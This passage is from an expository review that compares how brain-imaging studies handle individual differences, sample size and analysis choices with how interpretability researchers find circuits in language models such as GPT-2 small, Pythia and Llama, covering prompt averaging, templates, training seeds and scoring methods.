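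A separate analysis of single connections gave compatible results, although it measured shares of variance rather than shares of similarity. On average, the person accounted for 50% of the variance in a connection's strength, the task for 5%, the combination of person and task for 9%, and the day, alone or combined with the person, for about 2%.

The 333 regions came from a group map, so some of the apparent difference between people could have arisen because the regions fit individual brains poorly. When the researchers used regions fitted to each person, the individual effect shrank only slightly. Individual effects were strongest in control networks, such as the frontoparietal network, and group effects were strongest in sensory and motor areas.

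The small effect of the day depends on the study's design. Gratton and colleagues combined five sessions into each estimate, which averages out much of the day-to-day variation, and they scanned everyone at midnight. *Challenges in measuring individual differences of brain function* lists time of day, sleep, food and caffeine among the things that can change a scan. In a study that scans each person once, at whatever hour suits them, more of this variation will look like lasting differences between people.

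Later findings are mostly consistent with this. In *Minimal Variation in Functional Connectivity in Relation to Daily Affect*, a person's mood on the day explained less than 3% of the variance in connectivity between networks. *Idiosyncrasy and generalizability of contraceptive- and hormone-related functional connectomes* reports that group and individual factors contributed roughly equally to functional connectivity in two other datasets, both of young women.

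Task activation maps depended much more on the task, and less on who was in the scanner, than connectivity did. This fits the poor record of task scans at ranking people. Connectivity seems better for describing a person, and activation for finding out what the brain is doing at the moment.

### How many people it takes to link brain and behaviour

Even a reliable difference between brains may be unrelated to how people think or feel. To find differences that are related, researchers correlate a brain measure with a trait, such as cognitive ability or psychiatric symptoms, across many people. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) examined such correlations in three datasets totaling about 50,000 people.

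In 3,928 children, the median size of the correlations between brain measures and behavior was 0.01, and the largest 1% started at about 0.06. The largest correlation that held up in a second sample was 0.16. A typical brain imaging study has about 25 people, so a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. In a study that small, a true correlation of 0.16 can reach significance only if the study overestimates it by a factor of at least 2.5. Two samples of 25 could even give opposite signs for the same correlation.

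Replication rates rose slowly with sample size. With fewer than 500 people, about 5% of the significant correlations were significant again in a second sample of the same size, compared with 25% with almost 2,000 people. Stricter statistical tests made replication less likely, because only the most exaggerated correlations passed them. Marek and colleagues calculated that detecting correlations of 0.06 with 80% power takes about 2,200 people without correcting for the number of tests and 9,500 with the correction.

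Better measurement would reduce the number of people a study needs, but only up to a point. If a single connection has a reliability of 0.29 and a cognitive test 0.90, an observed correlation of 0.06 implies a true correlation of about 0.12. With perfect measurement, detecting it would take about 570 people instead of 2,200, but that is still far more than most laboratories scan.

Winkler, Pine and Linke (2022) object that larger samples with poor measures can only make trivial effects statistically significant. They would prefer more funding for new ways of measuring brain tissue and more reliable tests of behaviour. They seem right about how little the correlations are worth, because a correlation of 0.06 explains less than half a percent of the variation in a trait, whatever the sample size.

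Other researchers dispute how many people these studies need. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, accept that testing one brain feature at a time takes very large samples. But researchers can also combine many features into a model that predicts a trait. Marek and colleagues had tried this too. Their models' predictions correlated with the traits at 0.46 on average in the sample used to build them, but at only 0.17 in a second sample. Marek and colleagues concluded that such models also need thousands of people.

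Spisak and colleagues reply that the figure of 0.46 was inflated, because a model with many adjustable parts can fit the noise in the people it was built on. When they shuffled the scores so that there was nothing to predict, models tested on the same people they were built on still achieved a correlation of about 0.5. They removed this inflation entirely with cross-validation, the usual remedy, in which researchers build the model on some of the people and test it on the rest.

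Spisak and colleagues needed between 75 and 500 people to get replicable predictions for five of six characteristics when they used cross-validation and a different type of model. With the original type of model, fewer than 500 people were enough for three of the six. One of the six was age, an easy target that they included only for reference. Their data came from the Human Connectome Project, whose volunteers are young adults with an hour of resting data each, and they warn against generalising too far. Their result shows that such studies don't always need thousands of people, but the typical sample of 25 is still too small.

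A correlation between brain activity and a trait can also partly reflect a third variable. In the Human Connectome Project, activation during a working memory task correlated with cognitive ability at 0.34, far above the values for resting connectivity. When Marek and colleagues controlled for how accurately people did the task, the correlation fell to 0.14. Much of the original correlation may reflect the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on another.

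### More people or longer scans

Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between scanning more people and scanning each person for longer. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, worked out the trade-off by predicting 76 characteristics in nine datasets.

For scans of up to 20 minutes, prediction accuracy depended mostly on the total scanning time, which is the number of people multiplied by the minutes per person. Doubling the number of people therefore improved accuracy about as much as doubling the scan length. Beyond 20 minutes, adding people helped more than lengthening the scans. In one example, 200 people with 14 minutes of data each gave an accuracy of 0.33. Increasing the number of people to 700 raised it to 0.45, while lengthening the scans to 58 minutes instead raised it only to 0.40.

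Ooi and colleagues explain this with a model in which the uncertainty of a prediction has two parts. With N people scanned for T minutes each, one part is proportional to 1/N and the other to 1/(N × T). Scanning more people reduces both parts, while scanning for longer reduces only the second. When scans are short, the second part is so large that adding people and scanning for longer help about equally.

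But each new person also costs money to recruit and test. Suppose scanning costs $500 an hour, each person costs another $500, and the budget is $1 million. With 10-minute scans, a laboratory can afford about 1,710 people and 290 hours of data. Under the model, the best scan length is 34.5 minutes, which allows about 1,270 people and 730 hours. If each person costs $5,000, for example because the study includes PET scans, the best length rises to 159 minutes. On average across many such scenarios, 30-minute scans were the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy, and cost 22% less than 10-minute scans.

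These results apply to predicting traits, and other questions require a different balance. For example, a laboratory that can afford 60 sessions, using a measure with a reliability of 0.4 per session, could scan 60 people once or 10 people six times. The total variance of a single session in this example is 1.

| Result | 60 people, one session each | 10 people, six sessions each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the group average | 0.13 | 0.22 |
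| Error variance in each person's own score | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Expected correlation with a trait (true value 0.3, trait reliability 0.8) | 0.17, give or take 0.13 | 0.24, give or take 0.33 |

The first design is better for estimating the group average, and the second is much better for describing any one person. Neither is useful for linking the brain measure to a trait.

Marek and colleagues say much the same about small studies. They found that 25 people were enough for an accurate average map of brain organisation, and they recommend repeated scans of one person for individual maps. Small samples also work well when the researcher changes something and measures the effect within each person, as in a trial of a treatment. Spisak and colleagues mention a brain model of physical pain built from just 20 people. It later tracked changes in each person's pain very accurately in 20 independent studies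 with more than 600 participants.

Estimating how common a feature is requires both enough data from each person and enough people. Mapping network borders takes about 90 minutes of scanning per person. If about half the population has the feature, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 people, ten times as many as in the studies that discovered the extra network patches.

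### Seventy analyses of one dataset

Repeating a scan does not test the choices researchers make when they analyse it. A laboratory that uses the same software settings both times may get very reliable results, but another laboratory may still get different results from the same data.

In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave one fMRI dataset to 70 teams and asked each to test the same nine hypotheses about which brain regions would respond during a gambling task. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and their yes-or-no answers varied considerably. Researchers who bet on the outcome beforehand, including some who had worked with the data, expected more significant results than the teams found.

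Teams that reached opposite conclusions often had highly correlated maps before they applied a threshold. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps from all the teams, they found significant agreement about which regions were active. If an effect is close to the threshold, a small difference in smoothing or in the correction for multiple tests can determine whether it passes. The choice of threshold can make circuit maps of language models unstable in a similar way.

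## What counts as an individual in a language model

In a brain study, each person completes one or more sessions of many trials. A language model study has prompts, prompt templates, training runs and model families, and it isn't obvious which of these corresponds to a person. The choice matters because an average over trials estimates something about one individual, while an average over individuals may not describe any of them.

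### Is a prompt a person or a trial?

A prompt is in some ways like a trial. Wang and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through one network, much as an experimenter runs many trials on one volunteer. However many prompts researchers use, they are still studying one model. Suppose a head matters on all of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts. We can then be 95% confident that it matters on at least 99.7% of such prompts. But because only one model was tested, at the same confidence level as few as 5% of models could have such a head.

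Trials differ partly because of noise, though. A volunteer who sees the same picture twice will produce two different measured responses, whereas a model that receives the same prompt twice produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding errors. So if an edge has different exact scores on two prompts, its effects on them were different. In this respect, differences between prompts are more like lasting differences between people.

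Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact scores for the edges of GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs was often about half the mean. Such an edge might matter on every prompt, but more on some than on others, in which case the average describes a typical prompt fairly well. Or it might have a score of 1 on 80% of prompts and 0 on the rest, which gives a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. No prompt would then have the average score, and it would be more useful to report that 80% of prompts use the edge.

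The usual workflow cannot distinguish these cases. Rai and colleagues point out in their work on data-driven circuit discovery that averaging the scores treats every prompt as using the same computation, and that no step checks whether this is true. They also found evidence that a single task can involve several mechanisms.

A prompt is probably most like a single stimulus in a brain study, such as one photograph. The response to the photograph is part of one individual's data, but the photograph can also have its own effect each time it is shown. Averaging over prompts is reasonable if their effects vary around one typical value. If the effects fall into separate groups, adding more prompts gives a more precise estimate of an average across those groups.

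### Templates

A template is a sentence frame with slots to fill, such as "When A and B went to the PLACE, B gave an OBJECT to". *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that prompts from the same template mostly share a circuit, while different templates often engage different circuits. It might therefore seem better to treat the template, rather than the prompt, as the individual.

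Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, instead of letting people judge which prompts belong together. But every task then has a single circuit by definition, so finding one is no longer a discovery. The definition would still be useful if researchers could predict which circuit a new prompt will engage, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to do this yet.

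Which templates belong together also depends on the model. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the indirect object task, then grouped the prompts by how much their circuits overlapped. In GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups, depending on which of the two names came first. In Pythia-160M, an open model made for research, they fell into more groups, based on the wording of the sentence.

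Templates are more like the tasks in a brain study than like the people. Gratton and colleagues found that each person's connectivity changed in its own way from task to task, and models also seem to differ in how they respond to templates.

Wu and colleagues also argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. A few circuits might still cover nearly all the templates that people use, so a bigger difficulty is that researchers have no list of templates to sample from. They write their own and cannot easily tell how typical these are.

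### Training runs and families

A training run seems the best counterpart to a person. Its seed fixes the random choices in training, including the starting weights, so two runs that differ only in seed can produce different networks. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues trained ten image-recognition networks that differed only in their starting weights (*Individual differences among deep neural network models*, 2020). All ten were about equally accurate, at 84.4% to 85.9%, but their internal representations of the images diverged in the later layers. The researchers recommend that neuroscientists study groups of such networks, rather than single ones, when using them as models of the brain.

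Training runs that differ only in seed still have much more in common than people do. They are a bit like identical twins with the same experiences. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) lists other ways to create individual differences, such as changing the number of neurons or the amount and order of the training examples. If a mechanism varies between seeds, it will probably also vary between models trained on different data. But a mechanism that appears with every seed may still depend on the data or architecture the runs share.

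A model family is a set of models with similar designs and training, often in several sizes. It is more like a group of relatives than an individual. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reports that image-recognition networks from the same family were much more alike in how they classified images than networks from different families. Several models from one family therefore provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. If a study has n models, with m in each family, and the results within a family correlate at r, then

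effective number of models = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With three families of six models each and a correlation of 0.5, the 18 models provide about as much information as 5 unrelated ones.

The table matches the levels of brain-imaging studies with those of language model studies. A second scanning session corresponds to a fresh sample of prompts from the same templates, which shows whether a circuit is reliable.

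| Brain study | Language model study | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Prompt | Repeating a prompt adds no information |
| Task | Template | Which templates belong together depends on the model |
| Session | Fresh sample of prompts | The network has not changed since the last sample |
| Person | Training run | Runs can share all their training data |
| Group of relatives | Model family | Developers choose how the members differ |

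### Differences between measuring models and scanning brains

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, lists several advantages of studying artificial networks over brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and can return to the same neurons later. Different laboratories can also study the same network, which makes it easy to check each other's work. But ten laboratories that find the same circuit in GPT-2 small have still studied only one model, much like the 70 teams that analysed one fMRI dataset.

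Without scanner noise, differences between circuits must come from somewhere else. Besides the choice of inputs, Méloux and colleagues examined three sources:

- The corrupted prompt. They made corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the model's code for each token. When they changed the strength of this noise, different components appeared important.
- The estimator. Scores from edge attribution patching varied more relative to their means than exact scores did. The standard deviation was often larger than the mean.
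- The selection rule. As with thresholds in brain maps, edges close to the cut-off can easily drop in or out of the circuit.

Using more prompts makes the average score more precise, but researchers must still choose the corrupted prompt, estimator and cut-off on other grounds. Méloux and colleagues conclude that a circuit depends on the whole procedure used to find it, not only on the model.

Researchers can also intervene on any part of a model, while brain researchers mostly have to rely on correlations or on patients with brain damage. This makes causes much easier to test, but an intervention that has no effect can be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. If either of two heads can supply the correct name, removing one has no effect because the other still works. A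 researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing both shows that the model needs at least one of them.

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without correcting for multiple tests, they found voxels that seemed to respond. For language models, researchers can make a much better control by giving the same network random weights. If a method finds an equally convincing mechanism in the random network, its result in the trained network is weak evidence.

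Comparing models is harder than comparing brains in one respect, because an attention head's position within its layer is arbitrary, as Trott (2025) notes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. The outputs of all the heads in a layer are added together in the residual stream, so swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the model's behavior. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small could be in any of about 479 million orders. The neurons within an MLP layer are interchangeable in the same way.

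Separately trained models therefore have no template to align to, beyond the order of their layers. If every training run produced one name mover in layer 9, with a score of 1, averaging the scores by head number over many runs would give each of the 12 heads in that layer about 0.08. The averaged map would show no name mover. The misaligned brain patch in the earlier example still kept a peak of 0.38, even though its position varied by as much as its width.

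A researcher can avoid this problem by first finding the relevant head in each model, just as a functional localizer finds the relevant region in each brain. Researchers can also compare models without matching their parts. For every pair of images, Mehrer and colleagues measured the distance between a network's responses to the two images, then compared these distances across networks. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't change the distances.

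### One model or models in general

Trott argues that interpretability researchers usually want to generalise to a population of models rather than describe a single one. But a single model can be worth understanding for its own sake. A circuit in a model that millions of people use affects all of them, even if no other model has it. To study such a model, researchers need prompts that resemble what its users write, but they do not need models trained from other random seeds.

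Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write in *Zoom In* that if networks mostly had unrelated mechanisms, researchers would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. If mechanisms were largely the same everywhere, researchers could instead catalogue them, as in a periodic table. Olah and colleagues thought shared mechanisms were likely, but had only anecdotal evidence from image-recognition networks.

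To generalise, researchers need to say which population they are sampling. Trott defines a model by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and adds that prompts could be another dimension. No one knows what a representative sample of such models would look like. A researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 might expect it in copies of GPT-2 trained from other seeds, in larger models with the same design, or in all transformers, and each claim needs different evidence.

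Researchers also need to decide what makes two circuits the same. Trott proposes five ways in which they may correspond:

| Way of corresponding | What the two circuits have in common |
|---|---|
| Function | They do the same thing |
| Position | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Development | They emerge at a similar point in training |
| Relations | They interact with other components in the same way |
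| Configuration | They occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

The first, second and fourth resemble the ways of matching brain regions by function, coordinates and connectivity. Trott considers only function strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The others can increase confidence in the match or show how the models differ. For example, Trott found much more agreement across Pythia seeds in when a simple kind of head emerged than in where it emerged. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar pattern for heads that help resolve ambiguous words.

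Trott's main example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. If a text mentions "Harriet Vane" and later has "Harriet" again, an induction head helps the model predict "Vane". A head in an earlier layer first marks each token with the token that came before it. At the second "Harriet", the induction head uses these marks to find "Vane", the token that followed "Harriet" earlier, and raises its probability.

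By Trott's account, induction heads correspond across models in four of the five ways. They appear in models of various sizes, develop similarly during training, tend to lie at similar relative depths, and work with the same kind of earlier head. The last is true by definition, so it adds little evidence that the heads match. Trott does not claim that they correspond in the fifth way, configuration. Induction heads are also unusually promising candidates for correspondence, because copying a repeated sequence directly helps a model predict the next token. A circuit for a task that researchers invented may be less widely shared.

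Automated methods could reduce the need to generalise from one model to another, since researchers could search each new model for circuits. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how the circuits they found were similar or different. This seems right for scientific research, but someone responsible for the safety of one model might reasonably be satisfied with a good map of that model.

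A more practical objection is that few developers release several seeds of a model or its training checkpoints. Trott concedes that the problem is even worse, because the available models reflect particular research and commercial interests and are not a representative sample. But a question can be important even if it is hard to study. Researchers can use open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and they can compare the positions of heads without checkpoints. Trott used nine seeds at each of four model sizes. If all nine seeds of one size had a mechanism, we could be 95% confident that at least 72% of runs with the same design and data would have it.

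## Averaging over inputs: one circuit or several

Suppose a model uses ten of its edges on half the prompts in a dataset and ten different edges on the other half. Each edge scores 1 on the prompts where the model uses it and 0 on the rest, so these twenty edges each average 0.5 and all the others average 0. A researcher who keeps the top twenty gets a circuit that is perfectly faithful on every prompt, and may then explain how the twenty edges work together, even though the model never uses more than ten of them on the same prompt.

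A faithfulness test cannot catch this mistake, because it checks only whether the circuit contains enough to reproduce the behaviour, and extra edges don't make it fail. The researcher could catch the mistake by removing edges on one prompt at a time, since on each prompt ten of the twenty edges could be removed without changing the result.

When the mixture is uneven, averaging can instead hide the less common mechanism. If the model uses the first ten edges on 80% of the prompts and the other ten on the rest, the first ten average 0.8 and the other ten average 0.2. A circuit with only the first ten has a faithfulness of 1 on most prompts and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.8. Researchers often stop at the smallest circuit that reaches 80%, so they would miss the mechanism used on the other 20% of prompts. Scores can also cancel. An edge that scores +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the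 other half averages 0, so it is left out of the circuit even though it matters on every prompt.

### Mixing two real tasks

Rai and colleagues, in their work on data-driven circuit discovery, tried this with real tasks, including addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, in which a prompt says which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They found three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta: one using 600 addition prompts, one using 600 entity-binding prompts, and one using 300 of each. Each circuit kept the top 5% of edges, and the researchers tested it on 200 new prompts from each task.

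| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. The mixed circuit also scores higher than the entity-binding circuit on entity binding, though scores could differ by about that much between two random samples of test prompts.

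Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Since all three circuits are the same size, the mixed one contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it did addition equally well. So more than half of the addition circuit's edges were unnecessary for addition, at least when the entity-binding edges were present. A model of this size has roughly a million edges, so a 5% circuit has about 50,000, which seems more than enough for two mechanisms.

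The pattern held in all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tried with this scoring method. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for completing repeated sequences scored −0.47 on indirect object identification (IOI), while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Once IOI made up just 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as a circuit found from IOI prompts alone.

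Plain edge attribution patching, a cruder method, gave the same pattern in seven of nine cases. One exception was the pairing of addition with entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding. Averaging can therefore merge two mechanisms or nearly erase one of them, and a researcher who tests only on the mixture may not notice either problem.

### Variants of one task

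Prompts for a single task may already form a mixture, which is a more realistic worry than averaging addition with entity binding by accident. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For example, some IOI prompts had three names instead of two, or used labels such as "Person X" in place of names. Some entity-binding prompts listed eight boxes and varied which one the question was about.

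They then took pairs of variants that differed in one respect and tested each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. They counted a transfer as a failure if the other variant's circuit performed worse than the variant's own circuit by more than chance variation in the test prompts would explain. The table covers all three models they studied.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
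|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. The failures also vary greatly in size. For addition, the shortfalls were at most about 0.03. For entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit for the eighth box scored 0.93.

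When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may contain the other. In Llama, the circuit for three names scored 0.98 on prompts with two names, higher than the two-name circuit's 0.90. But on prompts with three names, the two-name circuit scored only 0.57, compared with 0.98 for the three-name circuit. Handling three names probably requires everything that handling two names does, plus something more.

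The seven pairs whose circuits transferred in neither direction are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task. Three of them compare names with letter labels in IOI, one in each model. But no borrowed circuit in these pairs scored below 0.39, and in the better direction the shortfall was only 0.06 to 0.18. The circuits for addition and entity binding were much further apart.

The results for edges are similar. In these seven pairs, the two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.30 to 0.48, but the index was only 0.58 even when Rai and colleagues found circuits from two halves of the prompts for a single variant. For circuits of equal size, this means that the seven pairs shared 46% to 65% of their edges, compared with 73% for the two halves. The variants therefore seem to use partly different mechanisms, rather than separate ones. Brain maps need the same kind of baseline. *Quantifying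 the contribution of subject and group factors in brain activation* compares a person's distance from the group map with how well that person's own maps agree.

### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before averaging, then finding a circuit for each group. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge on every prompt.

2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. This turns the prompt into a long list of ones and zeros.

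3. Compress each list to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar lists.

4. Average the scores within each group and find its circuit in the usual way.

The algorithm receives no task labels. Yet when it grouped prompts from a mix of several tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task, in all three models. In GPT-2 small, each group's circuit was generally faithful on its own task and had close to zero faithfulness on the other. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked on both tasks, because each random group contained prompts from both.

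Within tasks, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, the method put the two variants mostly in different groups. The groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of these pairs, compared with two under random grouping. With only seven pairs, that difference could easily be chance. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

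The method also does not reliably determine the number of groups. Rai and colleagues used a statistical rule to choose it when they mixed tasks. Within tasks, the rule gave a median of ten groups where there were only two or three variants, so they set the number by hand. The clustering can therefore separate kinds of prompts that a researcher already suspects are different, but it cannot yet establish how many mechanisms a task involves. A clustering algorithm will also divide prompts that vary smoothly, so Rai and colleagues treat their groups as hypotheses to be tested by checking which prompts each group's circuit works on.

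Brain researchers have also used clustering to recover structure that an average discards. *Dissociating functional brain networks by decoding the between-subject variability* analysed scans of people sorting written words by meaning. It grouped voxels whose responses varied in similar ways from person to person, regardless of their average response, and found ten networks involved in this one task.

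### Tracing one prompt at a time

Franco and colleagues avoid averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, works out why each attention head puts its weight where it does. To set that weight, a head compares the residual stream at the current token, x_d, with the stream at an earlier token, x_s:

score(d, s) = x_d · Ω x_s

Here Ω is a matrix of numbers that the head learned in training. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into separate channels. Channel k has a strength σ_k and pairs a direction u_k in the current token's stream with a direction v_k in the earlier token's:

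score(d, s) = sum over k of σ_k × (x_d · u_k) × (v_k · x_s)

The stream at each token is the sum of what earlier components wrote there, so the score breaks down further into the contribution of each component through each channel. The tracing then has four steps:

1. Start with the components that directly raise the logit of the right name.

2. For each attention head among them, rank the contributions by how much they increase its weight on the token in question.

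3. Remove contributions from the top of the list until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to put its weight there.

4. Repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals, until none are left.

ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, the average IOI trace has 85 components and 154 connections. However, the method does not trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal, and Franco and colleagues have no general rule for choosing the threshold.

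They traced IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names, then grouped the traces by how many signals they shared. The traces formed two groups by name order in GPT-2 small and several groups by wording in Pythia-160M. The signals may explain the split in GPT-2 small. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and another head writes a matching signal at the final "to". The match leads one of the name movers to attend to "Kelly" and copy the name to the output.

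If the indirect object comes first, the second item in the pair is the wrong name. The same name mover still copies the right name, but it relies on more general signals about repeated structure. An automated system using a language model wrote these descriptions. By the researchers' statistical test, it found a meaningful description for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small. The researchers call the interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive.

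Whether GPT-2 small has one IOI circuit or two therefore depends partly on the level of detail. A list of important heads would include this name mover for both name orders, while a list of signals would distinguish the two orders. Rai and colleagues' transfer tests suggest that the two circuits are not independent. On prompts with the indirect object first, the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.59, and the circuit found on the opposite order scored nearly as high, at 0.55. On prompts with the opposite order, the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.85, and the circuit found on indirect-object-first prompts scored 0.52.

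Franco and colleagues found a similar mixture of shared and separate parts across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components, but some signals were specific to each language. Traces of the prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. The average distance between two languages' circuits tended to increase with the difference in their syntax (a correlation of 0.83), but this is weak evidence because four languages give only six pairs.

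### Ruling out noise

Two circuits may also differ because the scores are noisy, or because the measure of faithfulness is misleading. Wu and colleagues examined both possibilities.

The usual scoring method, from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. This treats all steps alike, although the edge's activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, instead multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step:

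usual score = (total change in activation) × (average gradient)

CEAP score = sum over steps of (change in activation during the step) × (gradient at that step)

Suppose edge A's activation changes by 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 over three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. Its actual effect on the output is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is also its CEAP score. The usual method multiplies the total change, 1, by the average gradient, 0.67, and gives A a score of 0.67. Edge B's activation also changes by 1 in total, but its gradient is a steady 0.5, so both methods give it the correct score of 0.5. The usual method therefore ranks A above B, although B has more than twice the effect.

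Wu and colleagues proved that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the edges' effects are additive, and that the usual method does not. To test whether this makes circuits more stable, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from each of three tasks and found circuits from each sample, one template at a time. They used two models from the GPT-2 family and two from Pythia. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with the usual method, and often more.

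However, the circuits were not consistently more faithful. The proof applies to a model in which all edges respond freely to the input, whereas testing a circuit holds the excluded edges at their corrupted values. Better scoring, somewhat like a better scanner, makes repeated maps of the same thing more alike but does not remove real differences between templates.

Faithfulness can also vary wildly from prompt to prompt even when the mechanism stays the same. For one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27, while a larger circuit missed it by about 80. This happens mainly because the formula divides by m(G) − m(∅), which is tiny when the full model's output barely changes between the clean and corrupted prompts.

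For example, suppose the full model's output changes by 4 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, while the circuit's changes by 3.6 and 0.3. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, an average of 1.95, even though its error is smaller on the second prompt (0.2) than on the first (0.4). Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the changes before dividing, which gives 3.9 ÷ 4.1 = 0.95. They also found that when the full model responds weakly, the scores are spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures less of the total. An extreme faithfulness value on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a different circuit for that prompt.

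### Is there a complete circuit for a task?

Wu and colleagues also used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Resampling noise is very unlikely to produce a pattern that follows the templates so closely.

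The greater-than task divides less neatly. The model has to complete a phrase such as "from the year 1352 to the year 13" with a later year. The circuits for most templates formed a smooth continuum, so any count of separate circuits would be arbitrary.

Wu and colleagues take the differences between templates as a sign that models use several redundant algorithms where a more intelligent model would use one. But some of their agreement templates pose different problems. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb is the last word, and it is the only word that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at earlier words are identical in the two runs, and no edge has to carry information between words. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the noun that determines the verb is near the beginning,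 so some head has to carry the information forward.

Even a model with no redundancy would need partly different edges for these two prompts. The deciding noun comes last in 6 of the 15 sentence frames that Wu and colleagues used, which may explain some of the division into two groups.

Differences between templates do not by themselves support Wu and colleagues' argument that finding a complete circuit may be impossible because the number of templates is unlimited. Their 15 templates fell into two groups. If these were a random sample of the templates people use, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 18% of templates need a third circuit. They were not a random sample, so the true share could be higher, but this uncertainty does not prove that finding a complete circuit is impossible.

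The argument also depends on what "complete" means. A circuit that is faithful on every template may well exist, since Rai and colleagues found single circuits that worked on two quite different tasks, but such a circuit may combine several mechanisms. Circuits with different edges may also implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues found structurally different circuits for a copying task that largely worked on each other's prompts.

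A more practical part of Wu and colleagues' argument is stronger. When researchers adjust a circuit to change a model's behaviour, the results on familiar templates may not carry over to new ones. Wu and colleagues tested the circuit from the "senators" prompt on the "teachers" prompt. The full model gave the right form of the verb 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one, but the "senators" circuit gave the wrong form 22 points more than the right one.

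The circuit failed to transfer. Wu and colleagues say that it pushed the model in the wrong direction, but it may have had no effect. Everything outside the circuit keeps its corrupted values, and the corrupted prompt favours the other form of the verb, so the model could favour that form even if the circuit did nothing.

Training models to have simpler circuits has not solved the problem. Wu and colleagues studied sparse models, which are trained to have mostly zero weights, on two code-completion tasks. On one task, circuits for different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary model closest to it in performance. On the other task, both averages were 0.39. Among the sparse models, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the extra overlap may only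 mean that more functions had to share the same parts.

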